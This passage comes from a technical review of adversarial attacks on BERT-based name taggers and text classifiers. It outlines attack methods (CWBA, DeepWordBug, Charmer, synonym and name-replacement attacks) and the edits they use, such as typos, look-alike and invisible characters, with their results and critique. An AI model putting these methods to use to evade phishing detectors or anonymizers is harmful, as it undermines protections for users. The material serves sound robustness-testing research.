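That gap probably overstates the value of gradients. Liu and colleagues remark that the words CWBA targets in NER are usually names. Only about 17% of the words in CoNLL-2003 belong to names, so two words chosen at random would both fall outside names roughly 69% of the time. The experiment therefore largely compares changing names with changing the words around them. A better gradient-free control would have chosen words at random from within names.

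Dirkson and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because both versions of their attack leave the names unchanged. But the unranked version also changed far less text, altering 6.9% of the context words compared with 13.8% for the ranked version. Its altered sentences had a median similarity to the originals of 0.983, compared with 0.922. They take this to mean that the unranked attack needs fewer changes when it succeeds. It may instead have stopped early or succeeded only on easy names. The unranked results also varied a lot between the three taggers they trained, with a spread of 4.3 points around the 9.5%.

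Other comparisons found much smaller benefits. Chen and colleagues tried five ways of choosing context words:

- at random
- by part of speech, taking nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs
- by grammatical links to a name
- by position in noun phrases close to a name
- by a gradient method that measures how each word interacts with the name

The attacks replaced the chosen words with random synonyms. Changing five words per sentence lowered F1 by roughly 10 to 20 points, with the largest drops when words were chosen at random or by gradient. Gradient-based choice had the advantage of keeping the text more similar to the original than random choice did. Choosing by part of speech was usually the least effective method. Choosing by grammatical links worked well when the attack changed few words but fell behind as the number grew.

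Five words make up a large share of a short news sentence, so a random choice of five will often include the important one. This probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier ablations. Yoo and colleagues' results also suggest this. Their ranked and random attacks both went through the words until the classifier failed or no words were left, with no limit on queries. The table gives their results for a BERT classifier on short film reviews, with substitutes from HowNet and from the dictionary WordNet.

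| Order of words | Success, HowNet | Queries | Success, WordNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, full greedy search | 78.6% | 214 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Deletion | 53.6% | 59 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Gradient length | 56.6% | 46 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Random | 48.8% | 49 | 53.4% | 24 |

With WordNet, deletion ranking gained less than one point over a random order and used 16 more queries. The benefit was larger on long texts. On Yelp reviews with HowNet, attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time with deletion ranking and 72.3% with a random order. On the film reviews, the full greedy search beat all three orders that use fewer queries, so a tester with short sentences and a large enough query budget may do better without a ranking. These results are for classifiers, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on taggers.

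A tester can also start with the words nearest the name, which requires no queries. Dirkson and colleagues found that successful attacks mostly changed words within one or two positions of the name, often verbs. Distant words mattered mainly in lists, such as a sentence that counts nuns and priests by nationality. They did not test whether deletion ranking improves on this simple order enough to justify its extra queries.

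### Jin and colleagues' attack

Jin and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Amazon, wanted to rank names and context words in a single list. They assumed an attacker who knows the tagger's architecture and training data. When they ranked words by integrated gradients, names almost never ranked highest.

| Share of context words | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Among all words | 83.2% | 91.1% |
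| Among top-ranked words, before correction | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Among top-ranked words, after correction | 81.3% | 91.4% |

On CoNLL-2003, names accounted for 16.8% of the words but only 1.1% of those ranked most important. An attack based on this ranking would almost never test how the tagger handles an unfamiliar name.

Their correction is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Its purpose is to remove information about the context from the vectors of the names, a step they call disentanglement. It has three parts:

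- The encoder turns the name vectors $E$ into compressed vectors $E'$, with access to the context vectors $C$.
- The decoder reconstructs the name vectors as $\hat{E}$, using $E'$ and $C$.
- The discriminator tries to reconstruct the context as $\hat{C}$ from $E'$ alone.

The training loss is

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(E, \hat{E}) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{MSE}(C, \hat{C})$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\beta$ is 0.5. Lowering $L$ makes the reconstructed names more accurate and the reconstructed context less accurate. If the discriminator cannot recover the context from $E'$, then $E'$ should contain little information about it. This works only if the discriminator is really trying. If all three parts simply minimized $L$, the discriminator could make bad guesses on purpose and the loss would fall without any separation. The discriminator therefore has to train towards the opposite goal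 on the second term, which the formula does not show.

The attack computes integrated gradients on $\hat{E}$ and $C$ and picks the one or three words with the highest scores. It replaces names with others of the same class and context words with a language model's suggestions. It then ranks the new sentences by their similarity to the original.

*Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, an earlier manuscript by Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, also gives results for two changed words, which the published version leaves out. The figures for one and three changed words are the same in both versions. The attack rate is the share of attacked sentences in which the tagger gets at least one name wrong.

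| CoNLL-2003 | Attack rate | Tokens modified | Similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 word | 36% | 11% | 91% | 82% |
| At most 2 words | 45% | 13% | 90% | 81% |
| At most 3 words | 54% | 22% | 84% | 79% |

The two-word row looks odd because changing a second word raises the modification rate by only two points, while changing a third raises it by nine. F1 falls by only three points when the number of changed words goes from one to three, although the share of sentences with an error rises by half. Jin and colleagues do not explain either pattern.

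Jin and colleagues stress that BERT-Attack succeeded on only 44% of sentences at the same modification rate of 22%. But Simoncini and Spanakis, who reported that figure, did not let BERT-Attack change names, whereas Jin and colleagues' attack could replace them. Yoo and colleagues warn that a higher success rate may come from looser rules about what an attack can change. RockNER is a closer match because it replaces names too. It also reached a 54% success rate, but it modified 35% of tokens and its sentences were only 64% similar to the originals.

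On OntoNotes, Jin and colleagues ran a version of their attack that changed at most three context words and no names. F1 fell by 10.7 points, compared with 4.8 for RockNER's random choice of up to three context words. The two attacks also found substitutes differently, so ranking may account for only part of the gap.

They also compared their ranking with random word choice in attacks on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. With one word changed, the ranking succeeded on 25.6% of sentences and random choice on 18.2%, at the same modification rate. Jin and colleagues also trained taggers on their adversarial examples, which made the taggers harder to fool.

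### A bias in the ranking or a fact about the tagger

Jin and colleagues describe the 98.9% both as a bias in the choice of words, which a correction should remove, and as evidence that taggers rely heavily on context. If the second description is right, the correction would hide a real property of the model.

Their ablations support the first interpretation, and the table below combines two of them. Its figures for the full method match those for the one-word attack on CoNLL-2003 and the three-word attack on OntoNotes. KernelSHAP estimates a word's importance by leaving out many combinations of words, and TF-IDF gives higher scores to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others.

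| Choice of words | F1 after attack, CoNLL-2003 | F1 after attack, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 90% | 58% |
| Random | 87% | 61% |
| KernelSHAP | 86% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients, uncorrected | 86% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients, corrected | 82% | 51% |

Without the correction, integrated gradients did little better than chance on CoNLL-2003 and clearly worse than chance on OntoNotes. If the top-ranked context words had driven the tagger's decisions, replacing them should have done more damage than replacing random words. The correction raised the attack rate from 25% to 36% on CoNLL-2003 and from 28% to 42% on OntoNotes.

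Names also matter more to these taggers than the uncorrected ranking implies. On OntoNotes, changing up to three context words lowered F1 from 90.3 to 79.6, while changing up to three words in names lowered it to 51.1. The larger drop shows that the tagger handles new names badly, but it is weaker evidence of how much the tagger relied on the original ones, because an unfamiliar name is a bigger change than a plausible context word.

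The way Jin and colleagues computed the scores may have caused the imbalance. They do not specify which of the tagger's outputs they attributed to the input words. If they combined the outputs for all tokens, most of the labels they were explaining were O, and context words would rank high because they produce their own O tags. The scores would then reflect how the tagger labels words outside names rather than how it recognizes names. Computing the scores only for the labels of the attacked name, as Dirkson and colleagues do with deletions, would avoid the problem without an autoencoder.

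The stronger evidence that the correction is accurate is that the corrected ranking did more damage than random choice while picking names about as often. The corrected figure of 81.3% does not show this, because choosing words at random would give about 83.2% and match the dataset just as well.

The extra damage is reason enough for an attacker to use the correction. Someone who wants to explain the tagger's errors should be more careful, because the corrected scores describe its response to reconstructed name vectors that it never receives in normal use. One could compare the two rankings directly by replacing each word separately with comparable substitutes, measuring the change in the name's logits, and checking which ranking better predicts that change.

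## Changing characters: typos, look-alike symbols and broken subwords

The smallest change an attacker can make to a chosen word is to one character, and a reader can usually still recognize the word. Character edits also work on names, which have no synonyms in the ordinary sense. The table shows the common edits applied to "Boston". Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, so swapping two letters counts as two.

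| Edit | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Bosotn | 2 |
| Delete a letter | Boson | 1 |
| Insert a letter | Bostoon | 1 |
| Substitute any letter | Boskon | 1 |
| Substitute the letter on a neighbouring key | Bosron | 1 |
| Substitute a look-alike symbol | B0ston (with a zero) | 1 |
| Change the case of a letter | BosTon | 1 |
| Insert an invisible character | Boston | 1 |

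In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish natural misspellings, which come from real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates, and accidental misspellings from intentional ones. An attacker's typos are intentional and usually synthetic, but the boundary isn't sharp because people could make almost any of the same typos by accident.

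The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the type of edit. The catalogue in *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) also includes removing vowels, shuffling the inner letters of a word, cutting off its last letter, respelling it by sound and inserting punctuation. Eger and Benz applied these edits at random and tested RoBERTa on part-of-speech tagging, which resembles NER in form because it labels each word (as a noun, verb and so on). At the highest setting, which altered up to 80% of the words, the tagger lost more than 80 points of its original accuracy with inserted punctuation, about 40 with common human misspellings and at most 10 with respelling by sound. Text this heavily altered is hard to read, so the ranking of the edits is more useful than the size of the losses.

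### How a typo breaks a word into pieces

In an example from Liu and colleagues, who developed the white-box attack CWBA, BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" whole because the word is in its vocabulary. It splits the misspelling "bosfon", which is not in the vocabulary, into bo, ##sf and ##on.

Each piece has its own embedding, which training adjusted whenever the piece occurred. The embedding for "boston" therefore reflects many sentences about the city. The pieces of "bosfon" (bo, ##sf and ##on) occur in many unrelated words, so their embeddings contain little information about cities. The model must then identify the word from these pieces and the words around them. That may be easy in "flights from bosfon to Denver" and hard in a line of sports results, where the name stands next to a few numbers.

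*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), which proposes a method for training robust models, offers some evidence for this account. Most whole-word changes left a sentence's embedding within a region around the clean sentences, while many character edits moved it outside. Edits that broke a token, such as deleting a letter, moved it furthest.

If this explanation is right, typos should do more damage to familiar names than to rare ones. The tokenizer already splits a rare name like "Sylvain" into four pieces, so a typo replaces some of those pieces with others, and there is no learned embedding for the whole name to lose. A tester could check this by sorting attack results by the number of pieces in each original name.

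Changes of case are harder to predict. *Small Data, Big Noise* found that they usually keep a word whole, but *DAMASHA* (2025), which tests detectors of machine-written text, lists random case changes among the edits that can alter tokenization. Both can be true because the effect depends on the model's vocabulary. An uncased BERT model lowercases all text first, so the edit disappears. A cased model treats "Boston" and "BosTon" as different strings, and its vocabulary may contain only the first as a whole word. Devlin and colleagues used a cased model for NER because capital letters are a strong clue to names, so case changes are worth testing when the tagger is cased.

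The effect of invisible characters also depends on the software. *DAMASHA* describes zero-width characters that leave a word looking the same to a person but disturb the boundaries between tokens. BERT's standard tokenizer deletes most of them before splitting the text, though other tokenizers may not. The phishing detector PiMRef avoids the problem by rendering each email as a page and reading the visible text with character recognition. The PiMRef paper reports a 0% success rate for attacks using zero-width characters, hidden page elements and white text on a white background.

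### DeepWordBug

Much later work uses DeepWordBug as its standard character attack. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, designed it for classifiers that the attacker can only query. It has four steps:

1. Score each word by how much the model's output changes without it.
2. Take the $m$ words with the highest scores.
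3. Misspell each one by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by substituting, deleting or inserting a letter. "Computer" becomes "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer".
4. Keep the total edit distance between the original and the altered text below a limit, $\epsilon$.

With a limit of four edits, the attack could swap two letters in each of two words or delete one letter from each of four words. Because the limit applies to the whole text, the attack could instead make all four edits in one short name, so a test on names also needs a limit per name.

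Gao and colleagues attributed the attack's success to how models of the time handled unfamiliar words. Those models had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so one typo could turn an important word into an unknown one. The attack lowered the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network by 68% on average over eight datasets. But it also lowered the accuracy of a character-level network, which had no unknown words, by 48%, so the explanation was incomplete even then. BERT seldom needs an unknown marker because it can build most strings from smaller pieces, so a misspelled name still gives a BERT tagger some information about the spelling.

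DeepWordBug searches for the best words to change but picks the typo in each word at random, although one typo may fool the model while another does not. Later attacks also search for the best characters to change.

### Random typos in biomedical names

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, tested whether typos alone, without any search, would disrupt a BERT tagger. They used BC5CDR, with separate taggers for chemicals and diseases. One version of BERT was pre-trained on PubMed abstracts, and another on PubMed and MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records.

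Araujo and colleagues first used a language-processing program to pick out the medical terms in each test sentence. In one test set, they swapped one random pair of neighbouring letters in every word of those terms. In the other, they replaced one character in each of those words with one from a neighbouring key. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100.

| Test text | Chemicals, PubMed | Chemicals, PubMed and MIMIC-III | Diseases, PubMed | Diseases, PubMed and MIMIC-III |
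|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.1 | 89.4 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Neighbouring key | 70.8 | 57.8 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Swapped letters | 58.3 | 72.8 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Araujo and colleagues describe the loss for chemicals as approximately 20%, which fits two of the four results, but in the other two F1 fell by about 35%. Oddly, neighbouring-key typos were much worse for one model and swapped letters were much worse for the other. The two figures for the model trained on PubMed and MIMIC-III may be printed the wrong way round. As printed, retraining that model on swapped letters lowered its score on them from 72.8 to 63.8, while retraining helped in every other case. If the two figures are exchanged, retraining helped in every case and the same kind of typo was worse for both models.

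For diseases, F1 fell by between 44% and 57%. Recall fell more than precision. With neighbouring-key typos, the PubMed model's recall dropped from 84.4% to 27.8% and its precision from 83.2% to 54.3%. The changes therefore mainly made the models miss names, the error that matters most for anonymization.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that diseases were harder because the dataset contains more of them, giving typos more targets. This explanation is weak because F1 is a ratio and does not fall simply because there are more names. Disease names may instead contain more ordinary words, each of which received its own typo, and a single wrong tag prevents an exact match. Also, the tokenizer splits many long, technical chemical names even when they are spelled correctly, so typos affected them less.

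These typos were random but frequent. In one altered sentence, "Two mothers with herat vavle protshesis were terated with warafrin during preganncy", half of the 12 words contain a typo, including "treated", which is not part of any name. The results therefore measure how these taggers coped with very badly typed text, and they do not separate the effect of typos in names from that of typos in the context. One or two typos in a document would probably cause much smaller losses.

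### CWBA: using gradients to choose the letters

BERT has embeddings for subwords rather than letters, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient for a single letter. CWBA instead replaces one subword with another. For example, changing the middle subword of "bo-st-on" from ##st to ##sf produces "bosfon", which has the same effect as substituting a letter.

CWBA first selects one or two words by the length of their gradients. It then splits each selected word into at least three pieces, even if the ordinary tokenizer would keep it whole. It takes the longest piece it can find in the first half of the word and the longest in the second half, and leaves the rest as the middle. For "dallas" this gives da, ##ll and ##as. CWBA changes only the middle. Sperduti and Moreo note that people read words with scrambled inner letters quite accurately, so keeping the beginning and end probably helps readers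 recognize the word.

The attack then has to choose a new middle piece from the whole vocabulary. Trying each one would take thousands of queries, and a choice between separate items has no gradient. CWBA replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of all the pieces, using a method called Gumbel-softmax. The weight of piece $j$ is

$$\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\phi_v + g_v)/T\big)}$$

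where $\phi_j$ is an adjustable score, $g_j$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature, set to 1. The model receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings:

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j \, e(j)$$

If ##ll had a weight of 0.7 and ##11 a weight of 0.3, the input would be 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. The gradient then shows which scores to raise. (The CWBA paper describes the noise as uniform. The standard method first transforms uniform noise into a Gumbel distribution, which matters to anyone who writes their own version.)

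A mixture that fools the tagger is not enough, because no real text contains one. CWBA therefore calculates the margin loss, the same one it uses to rank words, on two inputs. One is the mixture, and the other is the single piece with the highest weight. Adding the two gives $\ell_{\text{adv}}$, and the full objective is

$$L = \ell_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{vis}} + 2\,\ell_{\text{len}}$$

The last two terms are penalties that keep the change small. For the visual penalty, Liu and colleagues drew every piece in Helvetica and used an image-recognition network to turn each picture into a vector. The penalty grows with the distance between the new piece's vector and the old one's, so replacing "ll" with "11" adds only a small penalty. The length penalty grows with the difference in the number of characters. Both penalties substitute for edit distance, which has no useful gradient.

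After 100 steps of gradient descent, CWBA picks a piece, writes out the new word and runs the tagger on it. The ordinary tokenizer may then split the word differently. For example, the pieces bo, ##sl and ##on spell "boslon", which the tokenizer splits into bos and ##lon, so the tagger receives embeddings that the attack never tested. This happened to 31.2% of the altered words but caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

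The long pieces at either end help prevent re-splitting, because a long piece plus a neighbouring letter rarely forms another piece in the vocabulary. BERT has continuation pieces for 65% of all two-letter combinations, 8% of three-letter combinations and 0.3% of four-letter ones. The vocabulary also limits the attack, since CWBA can only produce words assembled from existing pieces.

### Results on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes

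Liu and colleagues compared CWBA with DeepWordBug and with Zéroe's look-alike symbols on 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs from each dataset. "Names changed" is the share of names whose predicted label changed, and the edit distance is an average per name.

| Attack on a BERT tagger | CoNLL-2003 F1 | Names changed | Edit distance | OntoNotes F1 | Names changed | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
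| None | 93.2 | – | – | 87.6 | – | – |
| DeepWordBug | 38.4 | 62.3% | 7.5 | 26.3 | 73.9% | 3.5 |
| Zéroe, look-alikes | 33.5 | 66.5% | 7.1 | 18.4 | 83.4% | 3.1 |
| CWBA | 14.4 | 87.5% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 96.2% | 2.1 |

CWBA did the most damage with the fewest edits, and on CoNLL-2003 it needed about three queries, not counting its gradient steps. In one OntoNotes sentence, replacing "French" with "Fr€nch" changed the word's label from a national group to an organization. Other models did little better on OntoNotes, where the attack reduced F1 to 0 for ALBERT, 7.1 for XLNet and 17.0 for RoBERTa.

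The figures for the other two attacks should be read with some caution. DeepWordBug's edit distance of 7.5 on CoNLL-2003 is longer than a name like "Boston", so many of the names it altered were probably unrecognizable, and a human reader might have mislabelled them too. Zéroe is an odd comparison because Eger and Benz designed it to apply random edits without consulting the model. Its average of 49.8 queries implies that Liu and colleagues added a search, which they do not describe.

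The CWBA paper also gives two results for the same attack on CoNLL-2003. F1 was 14.4 in the main comparison, with 3.0 queries and an edit distance of 2.9. In the ablation, F1 was 9.1, with 4.5 queries and an edit distance of 2.7. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. A general change of settings is unlikely to be the cause, because the ablation's result for news-topic classification matches the main comparison exactly, but a different sample of sentences could be. Since two results for the same attack differ by five points, small differences between these attacks are weak evidence that one is stronger than another.

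In the ablation, removing the two penalties lowered F1 to 6.2 but raised the edit distance to 4.7. With the penalties, the attack makes two fewer edits per name but lowers F1 by about three points less, which is a good trade-off for anyone who wants the names to stay readable.

Liu and colleagues had three people label original and altered text from four datasets, none of them for NER. The closest to NER were ATIS, which contains flight enquiries, and SNIPS, which contains commands to voice assistants. The task in both is slot filling, which means finding details such as a destination city.

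| Human result | ATIS | SNIPS | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on original text | 97.2 | 96.3 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| Score on altered text | 94.5 | 92.1 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| Altered words noticed | 99.1% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Altered words corrected | 93.3% | 90.5% | 83.1% | 82.4% |

People still labelled most of the altered slot-filling data correctly, while BERT's F1 on ATIS fell to 9.3. But a misspelled city in a flight enquiry is easy to restore, because there are few plausible cities and the sentence makes clear that one is coming. An unfamiliar surname in a news story is harder to restore. People also noticed nearly every altered word, so an attentive reader would notice these edits.

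### Charmer and newer models

The attacks above date from 2018 to 2022. Sperduti and Moreo found that research on misspellings has declined since large language models arrived, and that new methods for handling them have been particularly scarce. Character attacks, however, have improved. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced Charmer, which searches over both where to edit and which character to use.

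Charmer adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters of a text, so a text of $n$ characters has $2n + 1$ positions. Changing what a position holds can then insert a character (by filling an empty slot), delete one (by emptying its position) or substitute one for another. The attack tests each position by putting a space there, or by emptying it if it already holds a space. It keeps the 20 positions where this degrades the model's output most and tries every character in the alphabet at each. It then makes the most damaging edit and repeats the process until the model fails or the attack reaches its limit, usually ten edits.

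This method is thorough but takes many queries. For a sentence of 60 characters and an alphabet of 70, a single edit takes 121 queries to rank the positions and 1,420 to test 71 options at each of the top 20. The total of 1,541 is about three times the 512 queries that Simoncini and Spanakis allowed for a whole sentence. A faster version tests only the best position and needs 192 queries per edit.

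Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer on classifiers, not taggers. The table gives their results for BERT on AG News (news topics) and SST-2.

| Attack | AG News success | Edit distance | Seconds | SST-2 success | Edit distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| CWBA | 86.7% | 15.7 | 174.2 | 72.9% | 8.6 | 33.8 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 | 100% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

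On SST-2, Charmer overturned every correct prediction with an average of 1.5 edits. The comparison is also the best independent check on CWBA, which did worse than DeepWordBug on SST-2 and took almost three minutes per text on AG News. CWBA is therefore slow even though it makes few queries. The evidence for its lead on NER comes from its developers' own experiments.

The fast version of Charmer also succeeded against a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, on 93.5% to 97.1% of texts in three classification datasets. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current language models.

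Some researchers restrict character attacks to keep each word readable. The usual rules forbid changing the first or last letter, altering a word twice, changing words of fewer than four letters, or using anything but lower-case English letters. Under these rules, Charmer's success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell only from 100% to 96.7%, and the average edit distance rose from 1.5 to 1.9. A tester can adopt them with little loss of effectiveness, at least against an undefended classifier. A further advantage is that they preserve the initial capital in names.

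Charmer would need some adaptation to work on a tagger. Its loss would have to be based on the labels of the attacked name, and the tester would need a rule for spaces. Inserting a space turns "Boston" into "Bos ton", two words that need two tags. Deleting a space joins two words, each with its own tag, into one. Eger and Benz left joined words out of their part-of-speech test because such words have no proper tag.

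The older DeepWordBug attack can also fool newer encoders. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* used it against classifiers built on RoBERTa and on DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, and obtained enough successful attacks on each to fill balanced sets of 5,000 training and 1,000 test examples per dataset. These sets exclude failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate the attack's success rate.

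### A tagger that typos hardly affected

The 2026 test of PiMRef suggests the opposite. It applied DeepWordBug's edits to 385 emails to test the detector's BERT-large tagger, and to 4,536 brand names to test the model that matches claimed names to its database. For the matching step, it compared BERT with CharacterBERT, a variant that reads words letter by letter.

| Edit | Names recognized, before and after | Names matched by BERT | Names matched by CharacterBERT |
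|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 91%, 92% | 22% | 73% |
| Replace a letter | 94%, 94% | 22% | 75% |
| Swap letters | 90%, 91% | 15% | 85% |
| Repeat a letter | 92%, 92% | 20% | 92% |

The difference between the two BERT columns fits the broken-subword explanation. The matching model receives only the name, so it has no context to use when the name breaks into fragments, whereas the tagger can still use the surrounding sentence. CharacterBERT loses less because one typo leaves the other letters of the word unchanged.

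The tagger's stability is less impressive than it looks. Its developers had added misspelled names to its training data and did not test a version without them, so we can't tell how much of the robustness came from BERT itself. The edits also seem to have been close to random, since recognition rose by one point after two of them, which could not happen if the attack had kept only changes that made the tagger worse. The tagger also had only one kind of name to find, so it could not make type errors such as labelling a person as a location. The result is good evidence that a tagger with suitable training can handle ordinary typos in emails, but it does not show how the tagger would perform against a search like CWBA's.

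### When a typo leaves the correct label clear

Changing a few characters in a name usually leaves its correct label the same, but the exceptions are common enough to affect a test. Researchers often assume that such small changes to a text cannot alter the correct label.

A reader needs to recognize only the type of a name. If "Ekeus" becomes "Ekues" in "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", most readers won't notice the typo, and "official" and "heads for" still make clear that the word refers to a person, so a tagger that labels it O is wrong. The same goes for "B0ston" or "Fr€nch", which readers can still recognize as "Boston" and "French".

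When an edit produces a different word, the original label may no longer be correct. Deleting a letter turns "Boston" into "Boson" and the disease "gout" into "gut". Substituting one letter turns "Austin" into "Justin", and the rest of the sentence "Austin is growing fast" doesn't show whether the subject is a city or a person. Lowercasing the first letter turns "Turkey" into "turkey". In such cases the tagger's new answer may be reasonable for the edited text, which is the label shift described earlier.

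Short names are especially fragile. Two edits change a third of the letters in "Boston" but only about 15% of those in "Massachusetts", and one edit turns the WTO into the WHO. The correct label is still organization, so this last change is a fair test of a tagger, but it would be useless to someone impersonating the WTO. Edit distance can't distinguish a misspelling from a different word. PiMRef gives the example of "payppall", a misspelling of "paypal", and "payday", a different word at a comparable distance.

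A tester can remove most doubtful cases by rejecting any edit that produces a dictionary word or a known name, and by limiting the number of edits in proportion to the length of the name. For the rest, people should label the altered sentences without seeing the originals, because someone who has just read "Boston" will recognize it in almost any misspelling.

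## Changing words: synonyms in the context and substitutes for the name

A spell-checker can catch many typos, but not an ordinary word in the wrong place. Attacks that replace whole words therefore produce more natural-looking text than character edits do.

### One synonym at a time

Dirkson and colleagues illustrate partial success with the sentence "The Republic of China bought flowers", which is short enough to show every step of their context attack. The target is the location "Republic of China". The attack does not change the name or the stop word "The", so it can change only "bought" and "flowers". Suppose the deletion ranking puts "bought" first.

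1. The attack looks up the words closest to "bought" in a set of word vectors and keeps at most 50 with a similarity above 0.5. "Obtained" passes, but "forfeited" does not.
2. It rejects candidates with a different part of speech, such as a noun in place of the verb.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. It rejects sentences with a similarity below 0.8.
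4. It runs the tagger on the sentences that are left. If any of them makes the tagger mislabel the whole name, the attack chooses the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that changes the most labels and, in a tie, the one that most weakens the labels that are still correct. If no synonym weakens them, "bought" stays.
5. It moves on to the next word in the ranking.

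With "purchased", the tagger no longer labels "Republic" and "of" as part of a location, but it still labels "China" as one. The attack keeps "purchased" and tries synonyms for "flowers", now checking only the label of "China". If no synonym changes that label, the attack is a partial success.

Ordinary word vectors place opposites such as "bought" and "sold" close together because these words occur in much the same sentences. Dirkson and colleagues instead used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer and push opposites apart. They also set a higher similarity threshold than earlier attacks, which accepted any similarity above 0. With a threshold of 0, "dustpan" would have been among the 50 candidates for "cat".

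Some bad substitutes still got through. Each word has only one vector for all its senses, so the candidates for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "paddled". The part-of-speech filter also let "openness" replace "open".

### Results of the context attack

Dirkson and colleagues attacked three versions of each tagger, trained from different random starting points, and averaged the results. BioBERT and SciBERT are BERT variants for biomedical and scientific text.

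| Tagger | Dataset | Full success | Partial success | Context words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | CoNLL-2003 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 15.6% |
| BERT | W-NUT 2017 | 42.2% | 51.6% | 13.2% |
| BERT | NCBI disease | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| BERT | BC5CDR | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| BioBERT | NCBI disease | 20.9% | 30.1% | 9.1% |
| BioBERT | BC5CDR | 37.9% | 44.8% | 9.8% |
| SciBERT | NCBI disease | 26.4% | 39.0% | 8.7% |
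| SciBERT | BC5CDR | 45.0% | 53.3% | 8.5% |

The datasets rank differently if only completely missed names count, as they would for anonymization. Multiplying the full success rate against BERT by the share of those successes that were misses gives about 17% of names for CoNLL-2003, 20% for NCBI, 26% for W-NUT and 35% for BC5CDR. CoNLL-2003, the news dataset, drops from the middle of the ranking to the bottom because more than half of its full successes were type errors.

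On CoNLL-2003 and W-NUT, a single replacement was enough in over 75% of successful attacks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found that one substitution was also enough in most successful attacks on classifiers. These results leave out the sentences that withstood every change, so they don't show how often one synonym fools a model overall.

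Most successful replacements were within two words of the name, but this is limited evidence that changing nearby words works better, because almost every name has words next to it and only long sentences have words 20 places away. A fairer measure would divide the number of successful changes at each distance by the number of words the attack could have changed there.

Longer sentences and sentences with more replaceable words were more vulnerable, probably because they gave the search more substitutions to try. Shorter names were also more vulnerable, which may follow from the definition of full success, since a one-word name needs one wrong label and a four-word name needs four. Dirkson and colleagues also noticed, on reading the successful examples, that rare synonyms such as "salubrious" for "healthy" caused many of the errors.

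SciBERT was easier to fool than BERT by 6.2 points on both biomedical datasets, while BioBERT was within a point of BERT. Results varied by less than a point between the three trained versions of each model, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. BioBERT keeps BERT's vocabulary and original training text and adds biomedical text, while SciBERT uses a different vocabulary and different training text. Dirkson and colleagues suspect that SciBERT's specialized vocabulary is the cause, because it may handle everyday English substitutes badly, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the training text.

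### Replacing the name

The entity attack is simpler. For each name that the tagger originally found, Dirkson and colleagues tried up to 50 random replacements of the same type, leaving out any that made the sentence too different from the original. The attack succeeded if the tagger mislabelled at least one replacement.

It succeeded on 97.5% of names in CoNLL-2003, which seems to suggest that a BERT tagger can hardly recognize a new name at all. But the attacker had up to 50 tries. If each replacement has a probability $p$ of failing and the failures are independent, the success rate after 50 tries is

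$$s = 1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

With $p = 0.07$, $s$ is $1 - 0.93^{50}$, or about 0.97. A tagger that correctly labels 93% of new names would therefore produce the published result. Solving the formula for $p$ gives the last column of the table.

| Dataset (BERT tagger) | Success of entity attack | Share of successes that were missed names | Failure rate per replacement that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
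| CoNLL-2003 | 97.5% | 21.3% | 7.1% |
| W-NUT 2017 | 89.5% | 71.4% | 4.4% |
| NCBI disease | 99.2% | 100% | 9.2% |
| BC5CDR | 99.4% | 86.1% | 9.7% |

These are minimum values. Names are easier to recognize in some sentences than in others, so the average failure rate has to be higher to reach the same $s$. It also has to be higher where the similarity filter left fewer than 50 candidates. The true rate for CoNLL-2003 could in principle be anywhere between 7% and 97.5%.

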